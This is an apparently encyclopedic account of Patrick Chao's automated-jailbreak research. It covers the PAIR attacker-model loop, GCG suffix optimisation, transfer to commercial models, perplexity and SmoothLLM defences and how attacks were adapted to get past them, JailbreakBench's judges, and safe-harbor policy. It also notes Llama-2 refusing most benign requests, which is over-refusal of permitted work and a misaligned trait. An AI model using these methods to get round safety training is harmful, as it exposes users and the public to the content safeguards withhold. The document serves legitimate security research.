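# Patrick Chao's research on automated jailbreaking: PAIR and JailbreakBench

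## Patrick Chao and the problem of jailbreaks

Patrick Chao is a statistician and machine learning researcher best known for his work on automated jailbreaking of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. As a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, Chao was lead author of PAIR (2023), a method in which one language model writes jailbreaks against another, and joint first author of *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. He also co-signed a 2024 proposal that AI companies protect outside researchers who do this kind of work.

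Chao earned bachelor's degrees in computer science, mathematics and statistics at UC Berkeley, then entered Penn's statistics PhD programme, where Edgar Dobriban advised him. His other regular collaborators were Hamed Hassani, Alexander Robey (then a doctoral student of Hassani and George Pappas) and Eric Wong, a computer scientist who had built defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Chao's early work was on a more classical kind of robustness. In one paper he studied how to estimate an average when an adversary may shift the data by a bounded amount. He showed that the plain sample mean remains optimal, although folk wisdom recommends a robust estimator like the median, and that ordinary least squares remains optimal for linear regression.

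Chao began working on adversarial prompts in 2023. Wong's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a paper from that year, *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models*, with Natalie Maus and Chao as joint first authors, and PAIR followed in October. A Penn doctoral thesis in statistics, *Adversarial Robustness for Estimation and Alignment* (2024), is almost certainly Chao's, since its abstract covers the same projects: estimation under bounded shifts, adversarial prompts for text-to-image models, jailbreaks for language models, and JailbreakBench. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias, Chao and sixteen others, tests how well models do the paid work of 44 occupations, and OpenAI is the only affiliation on the paper. A computer science bibliography, *Patrick Chao*, lists it under the same person as the jailbreaking work.

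### Safety training and the attacker's problem

A language model first learns to predict text from the internet, much of which is objectionable, so the model can produce similar text. Developers then give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. This works in ordinary cases. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted that public chatbots will not generate obviously inappropriate content when a user asks for it directly. But they describe the approach as after-the-fact "repair" of models that can already generate harmful content. The models keep that capability after training, and an attacker tries to find a prompt that elicits it.

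Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the PAIR paper, wrote that job down as a search problem. Call the target model T and the prompt P. The model builds its response R one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. Write q_T(P) for the resulting distribution over whole responses. The attacker must then

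find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P).

JUDGE is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 if the pair counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it does not. In practice it is a classifier, usually another language model. Each attack also has an objective, the specific harmful content the attacker wants, so answering a different, harmless question does not count as a jailbreak.

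Most of the difficulty is in JUDGE, which must decide whether a response counts as a jailbreak. A response can be evasive, wrong, or harmful in tone but useless in substance, and a list of forbidden phrases can't determine which of these should count. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a response that the judge counts as a jailbreak. This rate will be too high if the judge counts harmless responses and too low if it misses real jailbreaks. Because the rate depends on the judge as well as the attack and the target, rates from different judges are not directly comparable.

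### Prompt-level and token-level attacks

Researchers in 2023 had two ways of searching for P. One was the prompt-level jailbreak, which uses social engineering in ordinary prose, so anyone who reads it can see roughly what the trick is. People wrote these by hand, which took imagination and many hours. Chao and colleagues observed that attempts to automate the writing still needed prompt engineering, hand-made test cases, or retraining a large model on objectionable text.

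Token-level attacks give up on prose and treat the prompt as a string of symbols to optimise. The leading example was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, three months before PAIR. GCG leaves the user's request alone and adds a suffix to it, at first just filler. The search then needs a number to push down. Zou and colleagues could not use the probability of one particular harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and the attacker does not know which the model would find most natural. They aimed at the beginning of the answer instead. They chose a target opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it, and defined the loss as

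L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix).

A low loss means that the model is likely to start by agreeing, and the hope is that it will then go on to fulfill the request. The restatement matters because a search aimed only at a first word of agreement could succeed with a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would then agree to something innocuous.

Lowering this loss is harder than the equivalent task for images. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but there is no such thing as changing a token very slightly. Trying every possible replacement at every position would solve the problem at an absurd cost, so GCG uses gradients to shorten the list:

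1. For each position in the suffix, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token there. This yields one number for every token in the vocabulary, a linear estimate of how the loss would change if that token took the position.
2. Keep the k most promising tokens for each position.
3. Draw a random batch of single-token swaps from those candidates, run the model on every one, and measure the true loss.
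4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and go back to the first step.

The third step is needed because the gradient gives only a rough estimate. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is nearly identical except that it picks one position in advance and looks for replacements only there. This difference raised the success rate at making the model output an exact target string from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG. To find a single suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over several requests and several models, adding a new request each time the suffix worked on the current ones. They elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model.

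GCG needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, to compute its gradients. The public has only black-box access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude, which means users can send prompts and read answers. To attack these models with GCG, an attacker finds a suffix on open models and reuses it unchanged, a method called transfer. Zou and colleagues reported transfer success of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the GPT figures were high partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, transfer depends on a similarity between models that an attacker cannot count on.

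GCG's other drawback is that it needs many queries, meaning prompts sent to the target model. When Chao and colleagues ran it for comparison, they used 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or about 256,000 queries for each harmful request. The target ran on open weights, so this number measures computation more than messages to a company. The result is often a string that no human can interpret, which gives a developer little idea of why the model complied. PAIR was an attempt to find readable jailbreaks automatically, with black-box access and few queries.

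### The safe harbor proposal

Much of this research violated AI companies' terms of service. In early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaking their models, and they could close the accounts of researchers who did it or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), whose 23 authors include Chao and Robey, proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments to people who do red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The proposal is a joint position, and the paper does not attribute any part of it to Chao individually.

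Under the first commitment, a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. This promise was meant to cover claims under two American statutes: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows them over circumventing technical protections. The company would also waive any terms of use that forbid the research. Under the second commitment, a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, run an access programme with independent review, hear appeals, and reinstate anyone it had suspended wrongly. Researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

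Several companies already had safe harbors, but only for conventional security problems such as account break-ins. The proposal would extend them to anything a company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. It would also stop companies from deciding alone who was acting in good faith, a decision Meta and Anthropic had reserved to their "final and sole discretion".

Their evidence of harm was partly documented and partly anecdotal. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. They withheld details of most other cases to protect the researchers. From conversations among themselves and with colleagues, they reported that people chose tamer topics over ones they thought important, or shared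 findings only with close contacts. They admitted that this sample leaves out anyone the rules had deterred entirely. It is therefore a poor guide to how much research never happened.

A safe harbor could give cover to people with bad intentions who call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues replied that protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer would assess afterwards. Someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would not be protected. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which come after the fact anyway, but a weaker one for account suspensions, because a company that sees a stream of harmful requests has to decide at once whether to cut them off. Longpre and colleagues conceded that the hard part of a technical safe harbor was telling researchers from attackers without placing a notable burden on developers. They suggested that universities or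 nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse traced to their access keys, or that companies could go on suspending accounts but run a transparent appeals process. They acknowledged that under the first option a company could pick only a few partners and leave out its critics. No company's promise could protect a researcher from criminal liability either, which matters where generating certain material is itself a crime.

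Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors still thought the scope ambiguous. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models if researchers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise, according to the blog post that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues published alongside the paper. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*. A year later, Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that independent evaluation still lacked legal protection, and that many researchers either did not report flaws or told only one developer when other companies' models had the same flaws. A jailbreak that transfers between models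 is an example of such a shared flaw.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, published a ready-made, voluntary legal safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers whom third parties sue. HackerOne's announcement contains no promise about account suspensions, although an exemption from the terms would remove one ground for them. The largest developers kept more control. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* described OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, whom the company selects and commissions itself, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. That same month *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still recommended both legal and technical safe harbors,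 and noted that developers could offer much the same protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

Legislation did not seem close. Disclose.io reviewed ten US state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none had a safe harbor for security researchers who use AI in their work, a group related to but distinct from those who test the models themselves.

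OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety flaws in March. It covers flaws such as prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads takes control of the agent, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. Excluding jailbreaks does not forbid research on them, but a researcher with a general method like PAIR could not expect the public programme to pay for it.

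## PAIR: using one language model to jailbreak another

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker language model writes a jailbreak in ordinary prose, a target model answers it, and the attacker uses the answer to improve the jailbreak. Chao and colleagues published the method in October 2023, then reran the experiments with a new set-up for a revised version in July 2024. All the models they attacked date from early 2024 or before, so the success rates are not evidence about current systems.

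### The four-step loop

An attack starts from a single objective. PAIR then repeats four steps:

1. Attack generation: the attacker model writes a candidate prompt P. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, contains the objective.
2. Target response: the target model answers P with a response R.
3. Jailbreak scoring: the judge reads P and R and returns a score S, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
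4. Iterative refinement: if S is 1, the attack stops and returns P. If S is 0, the attacker model receives P, R and S and writes a new prompt.

Let C be the attacker model's conversation history, which starts empty, and let q_A be its distribution over outputs, as q_T is the target's. One round is then

P ~ q_A(C), R ~ q_T(P), S = JUDGE(P, R), C ← C + [P, R, S].

PAIR needs only black-box access to the target model, not its weights or token probabilities. The attacker model has the whole history of failed attempts, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

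Along with each new prompt, the attacker model writes a short assessment of how the last attempt went and what to change. This is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The assessments also let a person follow the search. Chao and colleagues wrote three system prompts for the attacker model, each using a different kind of persuasion: role-playing, logical appeal and appeal to authority. Role-playing was the most effective and found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks for Vicuna.

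### Breadth and depth

One conversation between the two models is called a stream. PAIR runs N streams in parallel for at most K rounds each, so it sends the target at most N × K queries. In the 2024 experiments, N was 30 and K was 3, for a maximum of 90 queries.

That is a wide and shallow search, and Chao and colleagues chose it after trying deeper ones. When they let streams run for up to 12 rounds against Vicuna, jailbreaks were most likely to come in the first or second round, and each extra round added less. Beyond 50 rounds performance fell, because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. A smaller test in 2023, with 30 requests and GPT-3.5 as the target, had shown the same pattern. The likely reason is that a new stream starts from a new idea, while a later round revises one that has already failed. To keep the streams different from each other, they also set the attacker model's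 temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 1, and they set the target's to 0.

The finding means that refinement matters less than the method's name implies. The attacker model has not seen any answers from the target in the first round, so a first-round success cannot be the result of feedback. In those cases, PAIR amounts to sampling many persuasive prompts and checking each one.

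Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions to see which ones mattered. Against Vicuna in 2024, the full version succeeded on 93% of requests, the version without the written assessment on 87%, and the version without example prompts on 76%. But the full version had scored 88% in the main experiment, five points lower with what should be the same set-up, so the six-point drop from removing the assessment could easily be noise. The 2023 test, against Google's PaLM-2, gave the opposite ranking. Removing the examples lowered the success rate from 72% to 70%, while removing the assessment lowered it to 56%, a drop of eight requests out of 50. The two tests don't establish which part matters more.

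The choice of attacker model had a clearer effect:

| Attacker model | Success rate on Vicuna | Queries per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 came last, although it was stronger than Vicuna on standard benchmarks. Chao and colleagues suggested that Mixtral and Vicuna are more willing to write jailbreaks because they lack GPT-3.5's safety training, and that researchers can more easily make open models follow the required output format. Both explanations favour the two open models, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The first has some independent support, since in 2023 Chao and colleagues rejected Llama-2 as an attacker because it often refused even harmless prompts. Three models are too few to show how an attacker's general ability matters, a question later studies examined.

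### Success rates in 2023 and 2024

The 2023 experiments used 50 requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had built to test GCG. Chao and colleagues used a subset because the full set of 520 had many near-duplicates, including 24 requests for bomb-making instructions. Vicuna was the attacker, GPT-4 was the judge, and 20 streams of 3 rounds gave a maximum of 60 queries. The 2024 experiments used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, with Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, as the judge.

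| Target model | Success rate, 2023 | Queries per success, 2023 | Success rate, 2024 | Queries per success, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 11.9 | 88% | 10.0 |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 14.6 | – | – |
| Gemini-Pro | – | – | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 33.8 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant (1.2 in 2024) | 6% | 28.0 | 3% | 13.7 |
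| Claude 2 (2.1 in 2024) | 6% | 17.7 | 0% | – |

Every model that appears in both versions has a lower jailbreak rate in the second, even though PAIR had a better attacker and more queries by then. The requests, the judge and some of the model versions also changed, so the lower rates don't show that the models had become safer. The counts at the bottom of the table are also tiny. Claude 2 went from three jailbreaks in 50 requests to none in 100.

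The "twenty queries" of the paper's title also needs some care. In 2023 the average was below twenty for five of the seven models. In 2024 that was true only of Vicuna and of Claude Instant, where it rests on three jailbreaks. More importantly, these averages cover only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. A failed attack uses all 90 queries and does not enter the average. Counting the failures, the cost of a jailbreak for GPT-4 in 2024 was

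(48 × 23.7 + 52 × 90) / 48 ≈ 121 queries.

The same calculation gives about 22 queries per jailbreak for Vicuna and about 2,200 for Llama-2. These are the relevant figures for someone collecting jailbreaks in bulk, but an attacker who needs one particular answer would care more about the success rate.

Chao and colleagues also tested ten of the most popular handwritten jailbreak templates shared online. On average, a template worked on 56% of requests to Vicuna, 20% to GPT-3.5, 17% to Gemini-Pro and 3% to GPT-4. They warned that the comparison was unfair to PAIR because they had picked the most successful templates. But it also favored PAIR, which had up to 90 tries per request while each template had one. Still, PAIR's 48% success rate on GPT-4, compared with 3% for the templates, suggests that prompts written for a specific request could succeed where well-known templates mostly failed.

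### Comparing PAIR with GCG

PAIR was much faster than GCG, the white-box suffix search, and needed far less local memory. Against Vicuna, PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03 to find a jailbreak, using 366 megabytes of memory on an ordinary processor. GCG took 1.8 hours and 72 gigabytes of memory on an A100, a data-centre GPU. PAIR's memory figure understates the total it needed, because its models ran on other people's hardware, which the researchers paid to access. This arrangement also meant that someone without a GPU could use PAIR.

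The comparison of queries is less straightforward, because the two versions of the paper give different ratios. GCG uses 500 × 512 = 256,000 queries per request, about 2,800 times PAIR's maximum of 90. The 2023 version gives the ratio as "more than ten-thousand-fold", which fits a comparison of 256,000 queries with 20. The 2024 version gives it as "more than 250-fold", which does not fit 256,000 but does fit the 5,120 queries listed for GCG in one of its appendix tables.

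These ratios compare two different kinds of query. A GCG query only computes the loss for one suffix, and the model writes no answer. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) more precisely calls this a model evaluation. A PAIR query makes the target write up to 150 tokens. It also requires a call to the attacker model and another to the judge, which are not counted. When the target is a commercial model, PAIR's queries are also messages that the company can log and charge for. GCG can spread its computation over many requests by optimising one suffix for all of them, but Chao and colleagues ran it from scratch for each request.

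#### Transfer

Chao and colleagues took PAIR and GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna and tried them unchanged on other models. On GPT-4, 27% of PAIR's prompts worked, compared with 4% of GCG's. On Gemini-Pro, the figures were 25% and 4%. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, with 57% to PAIR's 52%. Almost none of the prompts worked on Llama-2 or Claude. PAIR's prompts transferred better when GPT-4 was the original target, with 71% working on Vicuna and 65% on GPT-3.5.

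The 2023 paper offered two explanations for PAIR's advantage. Readable prompts may exploit weaknesses that models share because developers train them on similar next-word prediction tasks, and companies may have patched their models against GCG's suffixes after those became public. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a paper on defences by four of PAIR's six authors, had reported a sign of such patching. About two months after the GCG paper appeared, they tested suffixes built on Vicuna. The suffixes worked on GPT-4 5.6% of the time, down from 34.5% in the GCG paper, while the rate on GPT-3.5 fell only from 34.3% to 28.7%. This difference would also explain why GCG did about as well as PAIR on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4.

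GCG also has stronger forms than the one in this comparison. Zou and colleagues had reached a 46.9% success rate on an earlier GPT-4 with suffixes optimised over several models and requests, counting a success if any suffix worked. PAIR therefore beat a basic form of GCG on GPT-4, and OpenAI had probably already acted against that form.

#### Defences

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that don't resemble natural text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

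log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Perplexity is low when each token is fairly predictable from the ones before it, as in a fluent sentence. A GCG suffix usually has high perplexity because its tokens are unrelated. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set. The filter therefore lets all of those requests through, leaving the model's safety training to refuse them, and rejects any prompt with higher perplexity. It caught virtually every GCG prompt they tried.

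Chao and colleagues set their threshold in the same way. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3% but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. PAIR's prompts consist of ordinary sentences, so a filter built to catch gibberish detects little in them. The filter had a larger effect on PAIR with GPT-3.5, where the success rate fell from 51% to 17%. Since the filter examines only the prompt, the jailbreaks that worked on GPT-3.5 were presumably more oddly worded.

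SmoothLLM takes advantage of another weakness of GCG, which is that its suffixes stop working if a few characters change. The defence makes several copies of the incoming prompt, randomly alters a small percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge checks each response for a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM returns a response that agrees with the majority. A person or a model can still understand a sentence with some typos, so one would expect this to do less against PAIR. That is roughly what happened:

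| Attack and defence | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR, no defence | 88% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 17% | 40% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 39% | 10% | 25% |
| GCG, no defence | 56% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 1% |

SmoothLLM still roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, a larger reduction than the filter achieved. Robey and colleagues reported similar rates under SmoothLLM (47%, 12% and 25%), but their undefended rate for GPT-3.5 was 76% instead of 51%, another sign of how much these results vary between set-ups.

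Both defences have drawbacks. Jain and colleagues found that perplexity filtering flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which they considered untenable for a filter that discards what it flags. SmoothLLM queries the model once for each altered copy of the prompt, and the typos make the model worse at ordinary tasks. In one setting, Vicuna's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. A variant of SmoothLLM answers the unaltered prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, and it matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) judged that altering characters gave only moderate robustness to PAIR relative to its drawbacks, and argued for changes that preserve a prompt's meaning.

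Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same limit for indirect prompt injections. Perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. Researchers still use both defences as baselines, for example in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026).

Chao and colleagues concluded that PAIR is "significantly harder to defend against than GCG". But they found their prompts against an undefended model and then passed them to a defended one, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the filter. Jain and colleagues had tried adapting GCG by adding perplexity to its loss, but found that the search could not lower both terms at once. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*,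 succeeded with a simpler change, restricting GCG to replacements that pass the filter. Their filter scored text by how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a large body of writing. When both attacks were adapted to this filter, GCG succeeded on 60% of requests for Vicuna and PAIR on 17%. For Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 24% and PAIR on 2%.

PAIR scored only 19% on Vicuna in that study even without a filter, so the filter does not explain its low score. Boreiko and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, and they gave every model Llama-2's system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Their result therefore does not contradict the 88%, but it does undercut the general claim that PAIR is harder than GCG to stop with a perplexity filter, which holds only if the people using GCG don't try to get around the filter.

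### What the success rates imply about safety training

A successful jailbreak is direct evidence of a gap in a model's defences. PAIR's 88% success rate against Vicuna is the least informative result, because Vicuna's safety training was weak. The results for GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro matter more because their developers had tried to make them refuse such requests. Without access to either model's weights, PAIR's automated attack still succeeded on about half of the requests for GPT-4 and almost three quarters for Gemini-Pro. The prompts were in ordinary language, so the weakness extended beyond strange strings that no user would type.

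Chao and colleagues cut off each response at 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so the judge saw only the start of a longer answer. The success rates therefore measure how often a model began to produce harmful content, not how often it gave complete and accurate instructions.

Chao and colleagues thought that prompt-level attacks would be harder to prevent than token-level ones because they exploit a conflict between training a model to follow instructions and training it to be safe. They noted that prompt-level attacks had been known for much longer than token-level ones "with seemingly no solution". PAIR's results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not test it against alternatives, such as safety training with too few examples of role-play.

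The near-zero results on Llama-2 and Claude are harder to interpret. The gap between 0–4% and 73% under the same attack shows that models of the same period differed greatly. Chao and colleagues credited extensive safety training, but the models also had different system prompts. Llama-2 ran with its default prompt, which told it at some length to avoid harmful content, while the GPT models had a one-line prompt that didn't mention safety. The Claude models had no system prompt, but a researcher with only black-box access can't distinguish what a model learned in training from any other safeguard the company has put around it.

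A low score doesn't show that a model is robust, only that one attacker model, with three system prompts and 90 queries, found few jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues acknowledged that these targets might need different prompts or settings. In their own 2023 comparison, GCG jailbroke Llama-2 on 54% of 50 requests, while PAIR succeeded on 10% of the same requests. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, later reached 100% on those 50 requests for both Llama-2 and Claude 2.1, using attacks tailored to each model. They noted, however, that the judge had wrongly counted several of the Claude 2.1 responses as jailbreaks.

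## JailbreakBench: a common test for attacks and defences

By early 2024 researchers had published many jailbreaking attacks but had no good way to tell which worked best. Chao and eleven co-authors from Penn, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI released *JailbreakBench* that spring and presented it at NeurIPS 2024. They said attacks were hard to compare because the field had no standard practice for evaluating jailbreaks, papers computed costs and success rates differently, and outsiders could not reproduce many of the results. Researchers had withheld their prompts, used private code, or attacked commercial models that later changed.

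### What the benchmark contains

The core of JailbreakBench is a list of 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The categories include malware, fraud, physical harm, privacy violations and tailored medical or legal advice. The team wrote 55 of the requests, took 27 from an earlier red-teaming competition and the HarmBench benchmark developed from it, and took 18 from AdvBench. A second list has 100 benign requests on matching themes, to test whether a cautious model or a defence refuses those too.

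Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 58% of the new requests, compared with 83% of those from AdvBench and 81% of those from the competition and HarmBench. The team thought an uneven mix of topics probably explained such gaps.

To make results reproducible, the team archives the attack prompts, and its software fixes the system prompts, sets the temperature to 0 and limits each answer to 150 tokens. According to the instructions in the *JailbreakBench* code repository, entrants to the public leaderboard submit one prompt per harmful request for both Vicuna and Llama-2, and can add prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The software sends each prompt to the model, and a fixed judge scores the answer. An attack may try thousands of prompts during its search, but it gets only one scored answer per request.

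### Choosing the judge

The first version of the benchmark used Llama Guard as its judge, as did the 2024 version of the PAIR paper. Both papers report the same small study, in which three experts labelled 100 prompts and answers. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly counted 7% of the other answers as jailbreaks. The researchers accepted the misses because they wanted a judge that would seldom call a harmless answer a jailbreak.

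The team used 300 labelled examples for the final version. PAIR produced 100 of the prompts, GCG produced 50, and a third attack produced another 50. The remaining 100 were benign requests from XSTest, a set designed to identify models that refuse too much. The correct label was the majority vote of three experts.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Jailbreaks missed (FNR) | Other answers counted as jailbreaks (FPR) |
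| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 60.9% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 5.5% | 11.6% |

The team chose Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, as the judge and gave it written instructions. They preferred a model with public weights because commercial models are expensive to query and can change.

FNR and FPR, the false negative and false positive rates, determine how far a judge distorts an attack's score. If p is the true share of requests on which the attack succeeds, then on average

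observed rate = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR.

For an attack that really succeeds 80% of the time, this gives

Llama Guard: 0.8 × 0.391 + 0.2 × 0.090 ≈ 33%

Llama-3-70B: 0.8 × 0.945 + 0.2 × 0.116 ≈ 78%.

One paper could therefore report 33% and another 78% for the same answers. The calculation assumes that a judge's error rate is constant, which isn't true. When PAIR attacked Llama-2, the Llama-3-70B judge counted no jailbreaks in 100 requests, although an 11.6% false positive rate would have produced about twelve even if every attack had failed. Presumably, flat refusals are easy to recognise and the errors come from more ambiguous answers. If so, an attack that produces many half-compliant answers will get more false positives than one that mostly meets refusals.

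### PAIR and GCG, scored again

The change of judge coincided with a reversal in the ranking of the two best-known attacks. These are their success rates on Vicuna, for the same 100 requests:

| Source | Judge | PAIR | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR paper, 2024 version | Llama Guard | 88% | 56% |
| JailbreakBench, first version | Llama Guard | 82% | 58% |
| JailbreakBench, final version | Llama-3-70B | 69% | 80% |

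In the PAIR paper, Llama Guard had two jobs. It told the search when to stop, and it also decided the final score. A search that stops at the first answer its judge accepts will also stop at the judge's first mistake. Suppose that the judge wrongly accepts a failed answer with probability f. Over n independent tries, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 1% and PAIR's maximum of 90 queries, this is about 60%. The real figure for PAIR must be lower, since its tries are not independent and many end in plain refusals. But more tries still mean more chances for a false positive, and the search keeps the first one it finds.

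If the judge misses one of PAIR's successful jailbreaks, PAIR keeps searching and may find another, so it uses more queries but can still succeed on the request. GCG produces one final suffix, and if the judge misses that jailbreak, the attempt counts as a failure. A judge like Llama Guard, which misses many jailbreaks, should therefore lower GCG's measured success rate more than PAIR's.

For this reason the team bars entrants from using the benchmark's judge in their own searches. A different judge will probably catch some of the mistakes that the search exploited. However, the repository's sample entry for PAIR lists the benchmark's own judge as the search judge. The same sample appears in the first version of the paper, so it may be out of date, but it leaves some doubt about which judge guided the PAIR run that scored 69%.

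The judge probably doesn't explain the whole difference. PAIR's results varied between runs even with the same judge, by 25 points on GPT-3.5. A change of judge alone doesn't explain GCG's numbers either. If its true rate on Vicuna was about 80%, the formula predicts a score of 33% under Llama Guard, far below the 56% and 58% in the two papers. Llama Guard may have been better at recognising GCG's jailbreaks than jailbreaks in general, or the later GCG run may have been stronger.

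GCG's new 11-point lead could be due to chance. With 100 requests, it is slightly less than two standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent, while PAIR's original 32-point lead was more than five. PAIR also stayed ahead on the commercial models, where GCG had to rely on transfer. PAIR scored 71% to GCG's 47% on GPT-3.5, and 34% to 4% on GPT-4.

### Low scores and transfer tests

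In the final version of the benchmark, PAIR succeeded on 0% of the harmful requests to Llama-2, and GCG on 3%. The first version had attributed Llama-2's robustness to training on jailbreak prompts. But another attack, which combined a handwritten template with an automated search, succeeded on 90% of the same requests. Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of the benign requests on these topics.

The team tested defences by transfer, as the PAIR paper did, using prompts found against an undefended model. Apart from errors by the judge, the resulting success rate is a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve, because an attacker who knows about the defence can send the archived prompts and also search for better ones.

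One of the defences replaced words in the prompt with synonyms. The team called it surprisingly effective, since no archived attack had a success rate above 24% against it. On Vicuna, the template-and-search attack's success rate fell from 89% to 2%. However, that attack had optimised its exact wording for an undefended model, so changing the words would naturally break it. An attacker who ran the search with the defence in place could look for wording that still works after substitution. Oddly, the defence raised GCG's success rate on GPT-4 from 4% to 15%.

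The template-and-search attack still succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna against a second defence, which removed words not found in a dictionary. This result is much more informative than the 2%, because it proves that the defence fails. The dataset's documentation accordingly lists testing a defence only on archived prompts as an unsuitable use. The software lets researchers query a defended model directly to design adaptive attacks. Boreiko and colleagues later used this kind of attack to get past a perplexity filter.

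### The case for publishing attack prompts

An archive of working jailbreaks can help attackers as well as researchers. The team shared its prompts and results with leading AI companies before release. It gave three reasons for making them public and acknowledged that not everyone would agree.

Their first argument was that the code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could produce jailbreak prompts themselves. This is at least as true now, since *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduces 30 attacks, including PAIR, in one framework. But a published prompt also saves an attacker the cost of searching for one. For Vicuna in 2024, this saved about three cents. The search may be long and expensive against a current model with stronger safeguards, and a published prompt would then be worth much more.

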